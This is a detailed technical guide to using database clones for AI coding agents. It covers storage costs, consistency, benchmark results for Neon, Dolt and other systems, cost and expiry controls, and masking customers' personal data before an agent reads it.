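The shop would have to change its database to get this. Ang and colleagues tested DoltgreSQL, a version of Dolt that works with Postgres client programs but stores data in its own way. When they added a column with the default value false in one test, Postgres recorded the default once, while DoltgreSQL wrote it into every row. A migration's running time in DoltgreSQL is therefore a poor predictor of its running time in Postgres.

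### How much storage a clone uses

If an order takes 200 bytes, an 8 KB page holds about 40 orders. The 400 million orders then occupy 10 million pages, or 80 GB of the shop's 1 TB. Adding the empty `delivery_region` column changes only a few of the pages where Postgres stores table definitions.

Updating one million orders in a clone takes far more storage if the orders are scattered across many pages. If each is on a separate page, the clone needs a million new pages, or about 8 GB. A random selection comes close to this worst case because it falls on about 950,000 different pages. A million neighbouring orders fit on 25,000 pages, or 0.2 GB.

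These figures are minimums because Postgres often writes the new version of a row to a different page, which changes both pages. According to boringSQL, an update can also change pages in indexes and free space maps, and vacuum changes more pages later. In boringSQL's test, updating 20 short rows left the clone with 160 KB of its own data.

The clone took two seconds to create and started small, but the agent's fill changes all 400 million orders, which adds at least 80 GB. If Postgres puts the new row versions on new pages, the total is about 160 GB before indexes, because all the old pages change too. Running the fill in batches, with vacuum in between, keeps the total lower because Postgres can reuse the space of dead rows. *How it Works*, PostgresAI's guide to DBLab, recommends a disk 30% larger than the production database, which leaves the shop about 300 GB to spare. One fill fits in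 that space, but two clones running it at the same time could need 320 GB.

A failed attempt also uses space. If the agent rolls back the fill inside the clone, the dead rows stay in the files. Resetting or deleting the clone lets the storage system free the blocks.

Ang and colleagues measured storage use in a test that imitated software development, with schema changes and fills like the shop's. Neon used 4.0 GB after completing only 25 of the 100 steps, while Dolt used 93.1 MB after completing all of them. Neon's usage figures update only once an hour, and the researchers advise treating the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still suggests that fills use a lot of storage in a system that stores page changes.

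Block size also affects how much data each change writes. With ZFS set to 16 KB blocks, the million scattered updates would take up to 16 GB before compression, because ZFS writes a neighbouring page along with each changed one. According to Freedman, Replit's newer storage keeps data in Google's cloud storage as 16 MB objects that it never alters in place. Changing a single 4 KB block can therefore cause a 16 MB write, 4,096 times the size of the one block that Fluid Storage would write.

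Freedman writes for Tiger Data and is describing a competitor's system. The factor of 4,096 applies only to an isolated change, because Replit's intermediate servers collect changed blocks before writing, so neighbouring changes can share one object. The orders table would fill 5,000 such objects, and a million scattered updates would rewrite all of them. That is 80 GB, ten times as much as with 8 KB blocks. Object size makes little difference to the full fill, which changes every part of the table anyway. Freedman also acknowledges that Google's storage is much cheaper per gigabyte than fast local disks, and that Replit originally built the system for its agents' sandbox files, which mostly don't change.

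### What makes a clone consistent

A database consists of many files that have to be consistent with each other. When a customer places an order, Postgres writes to the orders table, to its indexes and to the record of which transactions have committed. If a program copied the files one after another while customers were ordering, the copy could contain an index from 12:05 that points to orders missing from the orders table, which was copied at 12:00.

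A snapshot avoids this by capturing all the files at the same moment. PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup* explains that this is safe even while the server is running. The files look as they would after a crash, so a server started on them replays the log. The recovered database contains every transaction that the log recorded as committed before the snapshot and leaves out those still in progress.

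This works only if the snapshot includes the log and captures every disk at the same moment. Suppose the shop keeps its tables on one disk and its log on another, and a script takes the two snapshots three seconds apart. The copy may fail to start or, worse, start with damaged data that the agent mistakes for a problem in production. When simultaneous snapshots aren't possible, PostgreSQL's documentation recommends stopping the server briefly or using PostgreSQL's own backup method, which tolerates changes during the copy. The same condition applies to a snapshot of a whole machine with several disks.

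Every clone of such a snapshot must replay the log before the agent can connect. If Postgres has written 1,000 MB of log since its last checkpoint and the clone replays 20 MB a second, as the shop's replica did, the agent waits 50 seconds. Running a checkpoint just before the snapshot shortens the wait.

A clean shutdown before the snapshot removes it entirely. FN2's *A Disposable Postgres for Ephemeral Dev Environments in 300 ms* describes a small set-up built on this idea. FN2 is a company whose software comes mostly from AI agents, with 20 to 50 of them working at once on a busy day. Each code branch that an agent uploads gets its own database. Every night a script does the following:

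1. It exports FN2's shared test database and loads it into a new Postgres server.
2. It gathers the statistics that Postgres uses to plan queries.
3. It shuts the server down cleanly.
4. It takes a ZFS snapshot.

Servers started on clones of this snapshot have no log to replay. One clone accepted connections after 283 milliseconds, and eight created in a row took 2.5 seconds. Nine running databases occupied 454 MB in total, compared with about 2.7 GB for nine full copies.

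The source database is only about 300 MB, though, and the nightly export and load take 27 seconds. If that time grew in proportion to size, the shop's 1 TB would take about 25 hours, too long for a nightly rebuild. FN2 says that at 100 times its present size it would switch to a replica like DBLab's, which follows its source continuously. The shop could then run recovery only once per refresh, by starting one clone, letting it recover, shutting it down cleanly and taking a snapshot for all later clones.

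Neon keeps a clone consistent by creating it at a specific position in the write-ahead log, so the clone excludes any transaction that commits after that position. PostgreSQL 18's file clone is consistent because no other sessions can be connected to the source database during the copy and a checkpoint runs beforehand.

### What a clone still shares with its parent

Neither a clone nor its parent can change the data the other reads, but both depend on the same storage and, in some systems, the same processors. Each system also has to keep some old data for as long as a clone needs it.

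| System | Processor and memory | What the storage keeps for a clone |
|---|---|---|
| DBLab | One machine for all clones | All blocks of the snapshot |
| PostgreSQL 18 file clone | The parent's own database server | Old versions of blocks that the parent has changed |
| Aurora | A separate database server | Pages that the clone still uses, even after the parent's deletion |
| Neon | A separate database server | The parent's history up to the clone's starting position |
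| Dolt | One server process for all clones | Every piece of the tree that the clone uses |

On a shared machine, one agent's fill can slow down everyone else's clones or use up the disk, so FN2 limits each clone to 40 GB of disk, 3 GB of memory and the equivalent of four processor cores. The shop's fill would hit that disk limit less than halfway through, so the shop would have to base its own limits on the arithmetic above.

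ZFS can't destroy a snapshot while a clone of it exists, according to Ubuntu's copy of the ZFS manual, so a forgotten clone can keep old data on the disk. If customers' orders change a different 20 GB of blocks on DBLab's copy each day, a clone that an agent forgot two weeks ago could be holding 280 GB of old blocks, almost all of the spare space. FN2 deletes each clone along with its code branch and removes any leftovers after 14 days. It also has ZFS delete old snapshots as soon as their last clone is gone, so the nightly refresh can't break a database that an agent is using.

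Aurora lets its users delete the parent first, but this raises the clone owner's bill. In AWS's example, the owner of a clone of a 1,000-page database pays only for the 100 pages the clone has changed. After someone deletes the parent, the owner pays for all 1,000. If there are two clones, Aurora divides the parent's pages between them for billing.

A clone usually also has its parent's passwords, because Postgres stores accounts with the data. An Aurora clone keeps the parent's main user name and password, and FN2's clones accept the same logins as its test database. If the shop gives its agent one of these passwords to use on the clone, the agent can also log in to production unless something blocks the connection.

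### Why a clone is not a backup

A clone can rescue data after some mistakes. If the agent clones the database at noon and someone drops the orders table on production at one o'clock, the clone still has every order placed before noon. Neon and Lakebase also store the database's history, so the shop could create a clone after the mistake from the last moment before it. The rollback that recovered Lemkin's records relied on this kind of history.

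Physical damage, however, can affect both databases, because they share each block until one of them changes it. If a shared block becomes unreadable and the storage system has no spare copy, both lose the orders in it. Replicated storage makes this less likely, but parent and clone still fail together if the whole storage system does. An Aurora clone must also be in the same region as its parent.

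The control plane is also a risk because the parent and its clones often belong to the same account. The `terraform destroy` command at DataTalks.Club would also have deleted a clone if the same Terraform files had managed it.

The agent is also meant to change the clone, so nobody can rely on its contents being the same an hour later. FN2 even turns off the setting that makes Postgres wait until data is safely on disk. A power cut could ruin its clones, but FN2 can replace each one in 300 milliseconds.

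A snapshot can be the first step towards a backup. PostgreSQL's documentation describes taking a snapshot, copying the whole data directory from it to another device, and then releasing the snapshot. The copy shares no blocks with production, so it takes up a full terabyte and takes hours to make. The shop should keep it in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for.

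## How well clones serve many agent attempts

A developer testing the shop's migration might make one clone, run the script on it and correct the script by hand. An agent works more by trial and error, running a version on a clone, checking the result, discarding the clone and writing another version. It can also try several versions at once, each on its own clone. One version might work out the region from the first letters of the postcode while another looks it up in a table.

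More attempts often raise an agent's chance of success. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer questions by writing database queries. The success rate rose by 14–70% with more attempts, whether parallel or sequential. Those queries only read data, so they needed no clones. An agent that changes data needs a fresh state for each attempt, because changes left by one attempt can affect the next.

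Liu and colleagues also observed that agents on Neon created 20 times more clones and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans did. They don't explain how the clones and rollbacks were counted. The comparison could be per user, per project or across the whole service, and a rollback could mean undoing a transaction or resetting a clone. If the figures are totals, they partly reflect how many agents were using Neon.

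*How agentic software development will change databases*, by Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin, reports that projects on Lakebase, a service from Neon's owner Databricks, have about ten clones on average. Some projects contain chains more than 500 deep, in which each clone comes from the one before. Databricks published these figures about its own product, but they suggest that few projects need thousands of clones yet.

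Long chains of clones slow down reads, because the storage service may have to search the history of one ancestor after another to find a page, as Dange, Dragus and colleagues explain in *Lakebase* (2026). After a failed attempt, an agent should therefore clone the original snapshot again instead of the failed clone.

### The BranchBench workloads

BranchBench, which Ang and colleagues at Columbia University published in April 2026, tests how databases cope with this kind of use. One or more worker programs repeat a loop:

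1. Create a clone from the starting database or from an earlier clone, and connect to it.
2. Change its structure, its data or both.
3. Run queries that check or score the result.
4. Delete the clone, with a probability that depends on the workload.

| Workload | What the agent does | Workers × steps each | Changes per step | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Adds a column, fills it in and tests the result | 5 × 20 | 1 to structure, 1 to data | 10% |
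| Failure reproduction | Replays past transactions to find the one that caused an error | 1 × 10 | 5 to structure, 45 to data | 100% |
| Data cleaning | Tries different repairs for missing or odd values | 10 × 20 | 1 to structure, 1 to data | 0% |
| Tree search | Builds a plan one decision at a time | 10 × 100 | 1 to data | 10% |
| Simulation | Plays out many random futures and combines the results | 1,000 × 1 | 50 to data | 100% |

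In a software development example from Ang and colleagues, an agent adds a loyalty tier column to a customer table on one clone, then makes a second clone from it and fills in the tiers there. Nearly every customer ends up in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first clone, where the column is still empty, makes a third clone from it and fills in the tiers using better thresholds.

In the tree search, an agent decides which warehouse should send each pending order. Each clone records one more decision and reduces that warehouse's stock. The agent scores the plans and continues from the most promising ones, so it must keep many unfinished plans at once. Ang and colleagues cite earlier work in which tree search raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%.

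The researchers tested Neon, Dolt (in its DoltgreSQL version), Xata, Tiger Data and two methods built into Postgres (version 18's file clones and ordinary transactions). Each workload had a two-hour limit. The full configuration used data for five warehouses and the settings in the table. The reduced configuration used one warehouse and fewer workers and steps, but kept the same mix of operations in each step. Neon and Dolt could finish every workload in the reduced configuration, so the researchers could compare their speed.

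### Which workloads finished

No system completed all five workloads in the full configuration. The table shows how many steps each system finished, where Ang and colleagues report it.

| System | Software development (100 steps) | Failure reproduction (10) | Data cleaning (200) | Tree search (1,000) | Simulation (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25 | All | 26 | 33 | 348 |
| Dolt | All | All | All | 170 | Unknown |
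| Tiger Data | Some | All | 16 | Some | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Postgres file clones | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |
| Postgres transactions | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |

Neon runs a separate database server for each live clone and allowed only 20 at a time. When Neon refused to create another clone, the benchmark counted the step as failed and moved on. Dolt has no such limit, but its reads became so slow that the tree search ran out of time. In the simulation, Dolt didn't shut down cleanly, so the researchers couldn't count its steps.

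Creating clones took far longer on Xata than on Neon or Dolt, but this is weak evidence about Xata's technology because the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests. Tiger Data was similarly slow to create clones, and it applied rate limits that its documentation didn't mention.

Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating clones and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt switches only by pointing the session at a different version of the data inside a running server, while Neon has to go through its control plane and may have to start a server. But Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as clones and changes accumulated.

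The separate servers help when many agents work at once. Neon's total read speed rose almost in proportion to the number of clones, up to the limit of 20. Dolt's stopped rising at four clones because its clones all share one process. Dolt was faster at looking up single rows because its test program didn't have to reach a hosted service over the network.

### Vendor replies and weaknesses in the test

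DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, replied twice in June. In its first reply, DoltHub (2026) attributed the 4,000-fold figure to reads in the simulation and said most of the other slow queries were two to five times slower. It also objected that BranchBench compares clones by opening a connection to each one and combining the answers itself, while Dolt can query several clones in one SQL statement. Ang and colleagues list such queries as something no tested system supports.

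DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced some of the slow reads to a more ordinary problem, an unused index. One query selected a range of about 100 orders by a three-column key, but DoltgreSQL failed to use its index for this kind of comparison and read all 150,000 orders. After a fix, the median time fell from 1,032 milliseconds to 1.58, compared with 1.50 on Postgres. A query from the simulation improved from 44 seconds to 4, still about 18 times slower than Postgres.

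These results weaken the benchmark's explanation of Dolt's slow reads. Ang and colleagues blame the tree in which Dolt stores its data, which they say grows with the number of clones and changes. But when they tested a single active clone, adding more clones to the system didn't slow reads from that clone. At least part of the slowness came from how DoltgreSQL planned queries. DoltHub reran only two queries, however, so its results don't show whether Dolt would now finish the tree search.

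Neon's result depends heavily on the limit of 20. In July 2024, Neon (2024) described the same default as protection against unintended usage. Columbia's DAP Lab, the group behind BranchBench, notes that Neon documents it as a soft limit, which suggests customers can ask for more. The lab still considers it a practical constraint, and Ang and colleagues reached it even on Neon's most expensive plan.

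The limit applies only to running servers, and Neon stops a server after five idle minutes by default. A search program that waited for idle servers to stop, instead of skipping refused steps, would probably have passed 33 steps. Server start-up alone wouldn't have used up the two hours. Dange and colleagues report that 95% of Lakebase's servers start in under half a second. At half a second each, 1,000 starts in a row would take a little over eight minutes.

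The comparison was also uneven. The researchers used Neon's hosted service because they couldn't get its open-source version to work reliably, but they ran Dolt on a machine they rented in the same Amazon region. Neon's figures for creating and switching clones therefore include network and control-plane delays. Its faster range reads are more convincing in this respect, since it had to send the results over the network.

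Three other choices limit how far the results apply to the shop. The tests date from March 2026, before DoltHub's fixes. They covered one task at a time, with no customers or unrelated agents using the database. The shop also has about 2,700 times as many orders as the benchmark's full configuration. The DAP Lab acknowledges that production workloads don't yet fully stress these databases, and that it designed the benchmark to anticipate future agents.

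### When a transaction is enough

An agent making a few quick attempts may not need a new clone for each. Postgres can mark a point inside a transaction, called a savepoint, and later undo everything after it. On a clone of the shop's database, the agent could work like this:

1. It opens a transaction with `BEGIN` and adds the `delivery_region` column.
2. It runs `SAVEPOINT empty_column`.
3. It fills in 10,000 orders and checks the regions.
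4. If they are wrong, it runs `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT empty_column`, which empties the column without removing it, and tries another rule.

Opening a transaction needs no new server or connection, and it was the fastest way to start an attempt in BranchBench. Transactions completed the two workloads that discard every attempt immediately after scoring it. One of these was the simulation, which neither Neon nor Dolt could complete.

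The simulation used 1,000 workers, so transactions can run in parallel in some cases. But the transactions share one database, and adding a column to the orders table locks it. A second agent that tried to add a column would have to wait until the first agent's transaction ended.

When the agent returns to the empty column, it loses the regions it has just filled in, so it can't keep two results to compare. If its connection drops, it loses the whole transaction. A test program on another connection can't see the new column, because Postgres hides uncommitted changes from other sessions.

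The agent also can't run the finished script for the shop's real migration inside a single transaction, because the script commits its fill in batches and each commit ends the transaction. The agent can use savepoints to settle the postcode rule, but it needs a clone to test the full migration.

### Choosing a system for the workload

For one migration test, it hardly matters whether a clone takes two seconds or two minutes to start, because the shop's fill takes about eleven hours. The shop should choose a system that runs the same version of Postgres as production, holds a recent copy of the data and has room for at least 80 to 160 GB of changes. DBLab, Neon and Aurora are candidates, depending on where the shop hosts its database. Dolt is a poor choice here because its running times don't predict those of Postgres.

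When twenty coding agents work in parallel, each needs its own clone that stays available while it writes and tests code. Neon runs each clone on a separate server, so one agent's heavy query doesn't slow the others. But twenty agents with one clone each would use up Neon's default limit, so none could open a second clone to compare two versions. The shop would have to ask for a higher limit first.

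A DBLab machine has no such limit on servers, but twenty full fills at once would add at least 1.6 TB to its shared disk, more than five times the free space. The agents could instead test on a few thousand orders in their own clones and take turns running the full fill.

None of the tested systems completed a search over thousands of saved states. Ang and colleagues conclude that Dolt suits workloads with many clones and light operations, while Neon suits those with fewer clones and heavy queries. Dolt is therefore the closer fit if each step reads and changes little data and the team can accept a database that isn't Postgres.

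A search program may also avoid most of the clones. In BranchBench's tree search, each step makes one data change and no chain is longer than 25 steps. The program could store the updates that lead to each state, replay them inside a transaction, score the result and roll back. Ten workers would need only one clone each, to avoid waiting for each other's locks. BranchBench didn't test this method, and it would be far too slow if each step were a fill that took hours.

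### Expiry dates, clone limits and cost caps

Agents leave clones behind, and an expiry date removes them without relying on the agent to clean up. In Neon's web console, new clones expire after one day by default. According to Neon, clones made through the API or the command line, which an agent would normally use, have no default expiry. The program that creates them has to set one, and Neon's API allows up to 30 days.

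The clone's expiration date has to allow for the length of the job, because Neon permanently deletes the clone and its server when that date arrives (*New usage-based pricing plans*, 2025). One day leaves time for only two attempts at the eleven-hour fill.

Expiry dates work less well for a tree search. According to Databricks, a Lakebase clone can't have both an expiry date and clones of its own. The search program therefore has to delete old clones itself, starting with those that have no clones of their own.

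Hosts set different limits on the number of clones, and some count stored clones while others count running servers. Netlify's *Usage meters* lists limits of 20 to 225 clones per database, depending on the plan. Neon's free plan allows ten per project. A team should also set its own limit below the host's, because the host's limit mainly protects against extreme use.

A single test costs little, but forgotten servers can be expensive. In November 2026, Neon charged $0.106 or $0.222 per compute unit per hour, depending on the plan. If the shop's fill took eleven hours on a server with two compute units and about 8 GB of memory, the computing would cost $2.33 or $4.88. Twenty such servers left running for 30 days would cost about $3,050 at the lower price.

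Neon's automatic stop should prevent most of this, but it only takes effect after a period without queries, so an agent or monitoring program that queries a clone every minute can keep the server running indefinitely. Automatic scaling can also raise the cost, so the shop should set a maximum size for each server.

The monthly bill comes too late to serve as a warning. Neon (2026) describes an interface that reports each clone's usage, so a program can delete any clone that exceeds its budget. Neon meters usage hourly, so a runaway clone may add charges for a while before the program detects it. A firm limit on the number and size of running servers is therefore a useful second safeguard.

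A separate program should enforce these rules, because an agent can ignore a budget in its prompt. When the agent requests a clone, the program checks how many are running, creates one with an expiry date and a maximum size, and returns only the connection string. The program doesn't give the agent the Neon API key, because anyone with that key can create more clones and delete existing ones.

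## Masking personal data before the agent sees it

Anyone with a clone's connection string can read the clone's data. At the shop, that includes every customer's name, address and birth date, because copy-on-write shares whole blocks with production regardless of what is in them.

Suppose the agent runs `SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 20` to see what the columns look like. The details of twenty real people can then end up in several places:

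- The model provider receives them, and how long it keeps them depends on the contract and the account's settings.
- The agent's session log records them, often on a developer's computer or at a monitoring company.
- Test output may contain further rows. When an update breaks a rule on a table, Postgres can print the whole failing row in its error message, and build systems often keep such output for weeks.
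- A code repository keeps them if the agent copies a real row into a test file. Deleting the file later leaves the row in the repository's history.

Deleting the clone removes none of these copies, so the shop has to mask the data before the agent's first query.

### What clone services copy by default

Most clones contain real data by default, because Aurora, Dolt, DBLab and PostgreSQL 18's file clones all share stored data without altering it. Xata's *Postgres your agents create for themselves* advertises a clone "with a copy of real data" in about three seconds. An ordinary Neon clone is also a full copy, and Neon warns that if production contains personal data, "branching it directly is not an option".

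Neon offers masked clones as a beta feature. According to Neon's *Data anonymization*, a masked clone starts with the parent's real data. The user then writes a rule for each sensitive column and starts the masking, and the clone accepts no connections until the masking finishes. Neon's *Data anonymization API reference* lists the rules as optional in the request, so a program that leaves them out gets a clone with nothing masked yet.

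Upsun's masking rules and Supabase's sample data are exceptions. But masking rules protect only the columns they name. If a developer adds a `phone_2` column without a masking rule, the next clone will contain real phone numbers. It's safer to list the columns that may stay unmasked and mask everything else.

### Masking methods on three customers

The three customers below and their postcodes are fictional. The first two letters of each postcode stand for a region, and RD6 is a district within region RD.

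| id | Name | Email | Postcode | Born | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ruth Adler | ruth@example.com | RD6 2QT | 14 March 1984 | F |
| 102 | Sean O'Neill | sean@example.com | RD6 4BX | 2 November 1984 | M |
| 103 | Zoë Brandt | zoe@example.com | missing | 30 July 1951 | F |

Each method changes the rows differently:

| Method | Column | 101 | 102 | 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Email | empty | empty | empty |
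| Random replacement | Name | Mary Hill | Paul Grant | Joan Price |
| Keyed replacement | Email | 8f31c2@example.com | d07a94@example.com | 5be618@example.com |
| Format-preserving encryption | Postcode | QK3 8FK | TV3 5HJ | missing |
| Date shifting | Born | 31 March 1984 | 23 September 1984 | 7 August 1951 |
| Generalising | Postcode, born | RD6, 1980s | RD6, 1980s | missing, 1950s |
| Subset | Whole row | kept | left out | kept |
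| Synthetic data | Whole row | invented | invented | invented |

Deletion is the safest choice for a column that the test doesn't need. It fails where the database requires a value or the program can't run without one, such as the email address in a program that sends order confirmations.

Random replacement gives the program realistic data. But if the newsletter table also identifies Ruth by her email address, choosing a random replacement separately for each table breaks the link between them.

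Keyed replacement keeps the link between tables by combining each address with a secret key and putting the result through a one-way function, so `ruth@example.com` becomes the same code in every table. If the function used no key, an outsider could run a list of known addresses through it and look for matches. That attack is even easier on postcodes, since a country has at most a few million of them. The shop should therefore keep the key away from both the clone and the agent. Some ready-made functions are weaker. Neon's *The anon extension*, a guide to the open-source tool PostgreSQL Anonymizer, describes the tool's pseudonymisation functions as consistent but reversible.

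Format-preserving encryption replaces a value with another of the same length and pattern, and anyone with the key can reverse it. Two different inputs never give the same output, so a column of unique phone numbers stays unique. But encrypting region codes this way would ruin the shop's test, because it would produce QK, a code no region has, and move Sean's order from RD to TV.

Date shifting moves each date by a random number of days, for example 17 forwards for one customer, 40 back for another and 8 forwards for a third. All of one customer's dates need the same shift, or a parcel may appear to arrive before it was ordered. Amounts can be treated in a similar way. PostgreSQL Anonymizer has a function that changes each number by up to 10% in either direction.

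Generalising replaces exact values with groups. In Neon's example, an age of 54 becomes the range 50 to 59. A column that accepts only whole numbers can't hold a range, so the shop may have to store the lowest age in the group instead.

A subset exposes fewer people, but its rows are still real and need masking. It can also leave out the records that matter most. If only 40 of the 400 million orders lack a postcode, a random 1% sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them.

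Synthetic data consists of new rows generated to resemble the real ones. These rows don't correspond one-to-one with customers, but the generator may never produce a type of error it wasn't built to imitate. Synthetic data can also reveal facts about real people if it follows the original data too closely.

For its migration, the shop could delete the email addresses and replace the names at random. The postcodes need more care because the region depends on the first half, so the masking program keeps `RD6` and replaces the last three characters with others of the same type. Missing postcodes stay missing. A malformed entry could contain anything, even a phone number typed into the wrong box, so the program replaces each letter with a random letter and each digit with a random digit, and leaves spaces and punctuation alone.

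### Masking stored data and masking query results

All these methods change the stored rows. Some databases can instead leave the rows alone and mask query results. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* describes this feature of SQL Server and related products. Users without special rights see masked values, and programs need hardly any changes.

It works for a program with fixed queries, such as a support screen that shows the last four digits of a phone number. An agent writes its own queries, and the database still evaluates their conditions on the real values. Microsoft warns that users may infer masked values by filtering. To find Ruth's birth date, an agent could ask:

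`SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE id = 101 AND born < '1984-01-01';`

Each question with a 0 or 1 answer halves the range of possible birth dates. Eighty years contain about 29,200 dates, so 15 questions are enough to find the right one. The agent may ask these questions without attacking anyone, for example by filtering by birth date while it looks for the cause of a failed test.

A proxy that masks results on their way to the agent has a similar weakness. If it recognises email addresses by their pattern, it won't mask an address that a query has split at the @ into two columns.

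The migration adds another problem, because the agent needs the table owner's rights on its clone to add a column in Postgres. Microsoft notes that users with elevated rights see the real data or can remove the masking rules.

Microsoft describes result masking as especially valuable when a company exposes a database to an AI agent through MCP, but cautions in the same article that the feature isn't encryption. It does reduce accidental exposure, which probably accounts for most of the personal data agents pick up. Masking the stored rows is stronger, and changing them does no harm on a clone, so there is little reason to mask only the query results there.

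### Recognising people without their names

Suppose the shop masks only names and email addresses. The first row still describes a woman born on 14 March 1984 who lives at RD6 2QT. Anyone who knows Ruth's birthday and address can find her row and read her orders.

A common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. The shop first chooses the columns that an outsider might know, such as postcode, birth date and sex. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in those columns occurs in at least *k* records. This query lists the combinations that fail for *k* = 5:

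`SELECT postcode, born, sex, count(*) FROM customers GROUP BY postcode, born, sex HAVING count(*) < 5;`

Each of the three sample customers has a unique combination of postcode, birth date and sex, so *k*, the size of the smallest group with matching values, is 1. If the shop reduces postcodes to districts and birth dates to decades, and deletes the sex column, Ruth and Sean both become "RD6, 1980s". Zoë is still alone in her group, so *k* remains 1. The usual remedy is to remove her row, but that would remove a record with no postcode, the kind most likely to break the migration.

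Birth dates create most of the risk that someone can be identified. Suppose 10,000 people live in district RD6 and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so about 84% of the residents share theirs with nobody else in the district. If the data gives only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, each shared by about 62 people.

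In *Static Masking*, part of PostgreSQL Anonymizer's training material, the student hides the last three digits of each postcode and changes every birth date to 1 January of the same year. The next exercise is about singling out a customer despite this masking.

A good value of *k* can also be misleading. If all five people in a group bought the same medicine, an outsider who knows that Ruth is in the group learns what she bought. The query above covers only the customers table. Ruth's thirty orders, with their exact times, form a pattern that probably no other customer shares, so anyone who knows a few of her purchases could find her through the orders table.

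The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on EU data protection law, tests for these problems more broadly. The draft EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) has three criteria:

1. No record isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. A record includes everything known to relate to that person, even if it spans several rows.
2. No linkage: nobody can match the records to other data about the same people.
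3. No inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that they couldn't have learned from general knowledge.

Data counts as anonymous if it passes all three tests. If it fails one, it needs further analysis, because a unique record doesn't always lead to a person. The EDPB expects AI, and agents in particular, to make re-identification easier. An agent with a masked clone and web access has both things a linkage attack needs, so the shop should deny it web access while it works with customer data.

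### What column rules miss

A masking rule usually applies to a whole column, but personal data also appears in columns that nobody thinks of as personal. A delivery note might read "leave with Ruth at number 14, door code 4471", and a JSON field might contain a gift recipient's name and phone number. Attachments are often stored outside the database, so the clone contains only links to them, but those links may still open real invoices.

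Detection tools search such text for names, addresses and numbers. The most important measure of these tools here is recall, the share of personal details in the text that they find. If 20 million of the shop's delivery notes each contain a name, a tool with 95% recall will miss a million names.

Recall depends heavily on the text. A tool that does well on formal letters may do badly on hurried notes with spelling mistakes, so the shop should test the tool on its own notes. Staff could mark every name in a random sample and count how many the tool misses. Even if the tool finds all 300 names in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would leave 200,000 names unmasked in the full table.

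The migration doesn't use delivery notes, so the shop can replace them all with filler text of the same length and avoid the problem. For JSON fields, it can keep a short list of harmless labels and delete the rest.

Postgres also stores samples of common values from each column to plan queries, and these samples keep the original values until someone runs `ANALYZE` after the masking. Audit tables, which record earlier versions of rows, need the same masking rules as the tables they track.

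### One masked parent for many clones

Masking stored data uses up much of the space that copy-on-write saves. Suppose the shop keeps customers' details in a table of 100 million rows of 300 bytes each. Masking every row rewrites at least 30 GB. Masking ten clones separately writes at least 300 GB, which is all the spare space on the DBLab machine described earlier. If the shop instead masks one clone and makes the others from it, it writes the 30 GB once and all ten share it.

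These figures are minimums, as with the fill, and dead row versions may double them. The masked parent also saves time. At 10,000 rows a second, masking the parent once takes almost three hours, while masking ten clones separately takes 28 hours of work.

The shop could prepare a masked parent like this:

1. A program that the agent can't control clones production and blocks all other connections to the clone.
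2. It masks the data and compares the result with the original.
3. It runs `VACUUM FULL`, which writes each table to a new file without dead rows, and then `ANALYZE`.
4. It takes a snapshot of the result.
5. It creates every agent's clone from this snapshot.

An early Neon blog post describes using one masked clone as the source for more. DBLab can do this too. Tsechoev lists the command `dblab commit`, which saves a clone's state as a snapshot that other users can start clones from. PostgreSQL Anonymizer offers several ways to make a masked copy, including a masked export and "replica masking", which creates an anonymised clone of a database.

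The masked parent gets older every day, and each refresh takes another three hours and 30 GB. A weekly refresh is probably enough to test the region migration, since a week of new orders adds little to the existing 400 million.

### Getting back to the unmasked data

The masked clone began as a copy of real data, and several of the systems described earlier keep history, so the agent might reach the unmasked data in three ways.

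After masking, dead row versions in the database still contain the real names until Postgres removes them. An agent with superuser rights can read them using an extension that shows raw page contents. The clone's write-ahead log may contain old pages too. `VACUUM FULL` removes the dead rows, and the agent shouldn't be a superuser in any case.

The second way is to reset the clone. With DBLab, a reset command can specify an earlier snapshot, which might be unmasked. On Neon, resetting a clone that was masked by hand brings back the parent's real data, but clones made with Neon's masking feature can't be reset or restored. Neon's list of blocked operations doesn't include creating a new clone from a moment before the masking, so the shop should try this on a test project before relying on the feature.

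The third and simplest way is for an agent that has the API key to make a fresh clone of production, which rules inside the masked clone can't prevent.

All resets and new clones go through the control plane, so an agent that has only a connection string can't start them. The program that creates clones should accept only requests to clone the masked parent. A stricter option is to put the masked data in a separate account that has no history of the original. The shop can export the masked database and load it there, but this could take about a day for 1 TB, and the new account then stores a full copy.

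### What masking hides from the test

Masking removes some of the irregularities that break migrations. The shop has already seen random postcodes produce wrong regions. Other effects of masking are harder to notice because the test still passes.

Real data is uneven, and random masking can hide that. Suppose three million orders went to one parcel depot, and the agent's script works through the table one postcode at a time. On production, the batch for the depot's postcode takes five minutes at 10,000 rows a second. If masking replaces each order's postcode with a random one, those orders are spread across the country and every batch on the clone finishes quickly.

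Real data also contains duplicates that shouldn't exist, and masking can hide them. If two old accounts share an email address, a migration that requires unique addresses fails on production. Neon recommends the Random Unique Email function for columns that already require unique values. If it is used on this column, the two accounts get different addresses and the migration succeeds on the clone. A function that picks from a limited list of fake addresses can instead create duplicates, so the test fails for a reason that doesn't exist in production.

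Masking can hide bugs that real names would expose. An apostrophe ends a string in SQL, so a script that doesn't escape it fails on O'Neill, and a script that assumes plain English letters may garble Zoë. Neither fault appears if masking replaces these names with Paul Grant and Joan Price. A migration that shortens the name column to 50 characters also passes on masked data if the longest fake name has 20 characters, even when the longest real one has 80.

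The shop can check for these losses by running the same summary on the original and on the masked parent:

`SELECT count(*) - count(delivery_postcode) AS missing, count(DISTINCT delivery_postcode) AS different, max(length(delivery_postcode)) AS longest FROM orders;`

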